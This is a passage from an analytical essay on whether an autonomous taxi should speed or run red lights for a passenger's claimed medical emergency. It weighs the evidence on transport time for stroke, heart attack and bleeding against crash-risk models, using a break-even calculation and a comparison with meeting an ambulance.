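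In a cardiac arrest, the treatment a passenger needs is in the ambulance or wherever the nearest defibrillator is, so the delay that matters is the time until chest compressions and a shock.

For a heart attack without cardiac arrest, the ambulance crew and the hospital both matter. The crew can give drugs, restart the heart if it stops, and arrange for the hospital to be ready. The hospital can reopen the blocked artery, but it won't have prepared for a passenger who arrives by taxi unless a remote assistant calls ahead.

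Stroke patients need treatment in a hospital, where clot-dissolving drugs can help up to 4.5 hours after a stroke and surgical clot removal up to 24 hours. Wham and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute saved before clot removal gives the patient an extra week of independent life. At that rate, the 3 minutes saved by speeding would give a patient three more weeks of independent life, but fewer than 6% of the stroke patients in their study had a clot removed.

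Lawful measures may help stroke patients more than speeding does. When ambulance crews warned the hospital of a suspected stroke, the wait for a scan was 31% shorter. On a 20-minute wait, that is about 6 minutes, twice what speeding saves on the 11-minute trip. The choice of hospital may matter even more, because patients taken to a certified primary stroke centre had far higher odds of going home than those taken to an uncertified hospital. Part of that difference may come from differences between the patients taken to each kind of hospital.

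An ambulance crew can stop severe bleeding from an arm or leg with a tourniquet and give tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, but bleeding inside the chest or abdomen usually needs a surgeon. Even for internal bleeding, the evidence on transport time is mixed. Muller and colleagues cite studies in which longer journeys were associated with more deaths, but also one hospital where deaths from abdominal blood-vessel injuries rose sharply after average transport times fell by seven minutes. We can't use these results to calculate a single value for each minute saved.

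None of these studies gives a figure for labour. Speed probably matters little in an uncomplicated birth, and a bumpy, fast ride could make things worse. If the mother bleeds heavily or the baby does not breathe, an ambulance crew can start treatment that nobody in a taxi is equipped to give.

### How crash risk rises with speed

The most widely used formula for the effect of speed on crash risk is the power model, which Göran Nilsson introduced:

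new risk / old risk = (new speed / old speed)ⁿ

The exponent n is larger for more serious outcomes. *Drivers’ behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera* uses 3 for fatal and serious injuries. Raising the speed from 50 to 70 km/h then multiplies the risk by 1.4³, or about 2.7, and raising it from 50 to 100 km/h multiplies the risk by 2³, or 8.

Elvik (2009), in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, re-estimated the model from 115 studies and produced separate versions for urban and rural roads. A more basic objection came from Ezra Hauer, as *Investigating speed-safety association* recounts. In the power model, a 10% increase has the same effect at 20 km/h as at 100, which seems implausible. Hauer preferred an exponential model, in which each extra km/h multiplies the risk by the same factor:

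new risk / old risk = e^(β × increase in speed)

*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) found that both models fit newer data very well. Their estimates can still differ at extreme speeds. If β is chosen so that both models put the risk at 70 km/h at 2.7 times the risk at 50 km/h, the exponential model gives 12.5 times the risk at 100 km/h, and the power model gives 8 times. A cap of 20 km/h over the limit keeps the car in the range where the choice of model matters less.

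Both formulas are uncertain when applied to a single trip. Most of the data describe what happened when the average speed of all traffic on a road changed, often by a few km/h. A robotaxi in an emergency would drive much faster than the cars around it, and some early researchers thought that differences in speed, rather than speed itself, caused crashes. Elvik and colleagues found about the same relation for individual drivers as for average speeds, which gives some support for applying the formulas to one car. But people who habitually speed may also drive worse in other ways, and software would not have those habits.

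Comparing different roads can also hide the effect of speed, since fast roads tend to be better built. *Investigating speed-safety association* describes an English study in which faster roads seemed to have fewer crashes until the researchers compared roads of similar quality. A planner trained on raw crash counts could wrongly treat speeding as safe.

### A break-even test

These pieces can be combined in a simple test. Speeding should be unlocked only if

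p × b × m > c

where p is the probability that the claim is true, b is the number of deaths averted per minute saved in a true emergency, m is the number of minutes saved, and c is the number of extra deaths to expect among everyone on the road, including the passenger. All the figures below are per 100,000 trips or patients.

The estimate of c for the 11-minute trip starts from 7.0 crashes per 100,000 ambulance transports without sirens. Figures from Kupas and colleagues imply about nine deaths a year in US ambulance crashes. The national records contain 2,539 crash delays for 2016, so about one crash in 280 would be fatal. These counts come from different years and probably miss some deaths, so the calculation assumes one death per 100 crashes. Lawful driving then causes 0.07 deaths per 100,000 trips. Driving at 70 km/h adds 0.12 deaths per 100,000 trips with an exponent of 3, and 0.31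 with a more pessimistic exponent of 5.

A separate estimate from the siren data is similar. Ten extra crashes result in 0.1 extra deaths, or 0.5 if each comes with four more crashes between other vehicles. A reasonable range for c is therefore 0.1 to 0.5.

The 9.5-minute trip should be compared with the 11-minute trip to judge whether saving another 1.5 minutes justifies the added danger. Driving at 100 km/h instead of 70 adds between 0.4 and 1.9 deaths per 100,000. None of the studies above measures the risk of driving an unmarked car through a red light at speed. If we assume a one in 10,000 chance of a death at each light, the two lights add 20 deaths per 100,000, for a total of about 21.

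The benefit b is the hardest to estimate. Three values cover much of the range:

- **11 per 100,000.** This is an average for stroke patients. If ten years of independent life count as one life, a week for each minute saved comes to 190 lives per 100,000 clot removals, or about 11 when spread over all stroke patients. It leaves out any gain from earlier clot-dissolving drugs.
- **190 per 100,000.** This applies only to patients who do have a clot removed.
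- **1,000 per 100,000.** This is deliberately high. None of the 112 siren patients received urgent hospital treatment within the time saved, but with so few patients the true share could be as high as 2.7%. If all of those would otherwise have died, each of the 2.62 minutes saved about 1% of patients.

The value could also be zero, since the stroke study did not find better outcomes with sirens. The table takes p from the earlier illustration, in which 5% of claims are real before a check and 32% of accepted claims are real after one.

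| b | 11-minute trip, p = 5% | 11-minute trip, p = 32% | Further 1.5 minutes, p = 5% | Further 1.5 minutes, p = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 11 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 190 | 29 | 182 | 14 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 960 | 75 | 480 |
| **Extra crash deaths (c)** | **0.1 to 0.5** | **0.1 to 0.5** | **about 21** | **about 21** |

The 11-minute trip passes in every row except the first. At the average stroke value, it would pass if at least 1.5% of claims were real, compared with one in six under the invented figures used earlier. If b were only 1 per 100,000, the required share would be between 3% and 17%, and checking the claim would matter much more.

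The answer for this trip therefore depends mainly on whether b is zero or slightly above zero, and existing studies are too small to tell. If b were 11 per 100,000 per minute, the time saved by using the siren would have prevented about one death among all 3,161 stroke patients, which is too few for any statistical method to detect.

The number of minutes saved can change the answer too. If the car speeds for most of the route but then waits at red lights and arrives only 30 seconds early, the benefit at the average stroke value and p = 5% falls to 0.3, which is inside the range for c. The test also favours speeding because it leaves out non-fatal crash injuries but counts both death and lost independence from stroke.

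Whether the 9.5-minute trip passes the test depends on the risk at the red lights. At the average stroke value, saving the further 1.5 minutes fails the test even if every claim is true. If the chance of a death at each light were one in 100,000 instead, it would pass once somewhere between 14% and 23% of claims were true. A company would need strong evidence that the risk is that low before it let a car run red lights, and the pattern of ambulance crashes at junctions suggests the risk is higher.

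### When an ambulance is close

The test changes if an ambulance can meet the car. For a condition that the crew can treat, the patient's wait ends when the ambulance arrives or when the car reaches hospital, whichever comes first. The minutes saved by speeding then depend on the ambulance:

| Ambulance meets the car after | Saved by the 11-minute trip | Saved by the 9.5-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
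| 7 min | −4 | −2.5 |
| 10 min | −1 | 0.5 |
| 12 min | 1 | 2.5 |
| 14 min or more | 3 | 4.5 |

With an ambulance 7 minutes away, m is negative and both fast trips fail, whatever the values of p, b and c. Sending the ambulance also carries a small risk. Driving to a patient with sirens adds 0.8 crashes per 100,000 responses, or 0.008 deaths, assuming one death per 100 crashes.

An ambulance 7 minutes away is realistic in some places but not guaranteed. The Government of Jersey's *Ambulance Service vehicles* gives an 8-minute target for life-threatening calls, which the island's service met 61% of the time in 2021.

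For a stroke or internal bleeding, meeting an ambulance may not save time even when it is close. US guidelines allow crews up to 15 minutes with a stroke patient before they leave for hospital. A crew that met the car after 7 minutes and spent 10 minutes with the patient would leave at minute 17, 3 minutes after a taxi driving within the speed limit would have reached the hospital. The best alternative to speeding is then the lawful taxi trip, so speeding still saves 3 or 4.5 minutes and the earlier results do not change.

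For the passenger with chest pain, meeting the ambulance is better if the heart is about to stop, but driving to the hospital may be better if an artery is blocked and the heart keeps beating. A remote assistant cannot tell which is the case, so a dispatcher would have to decide where the car should go.
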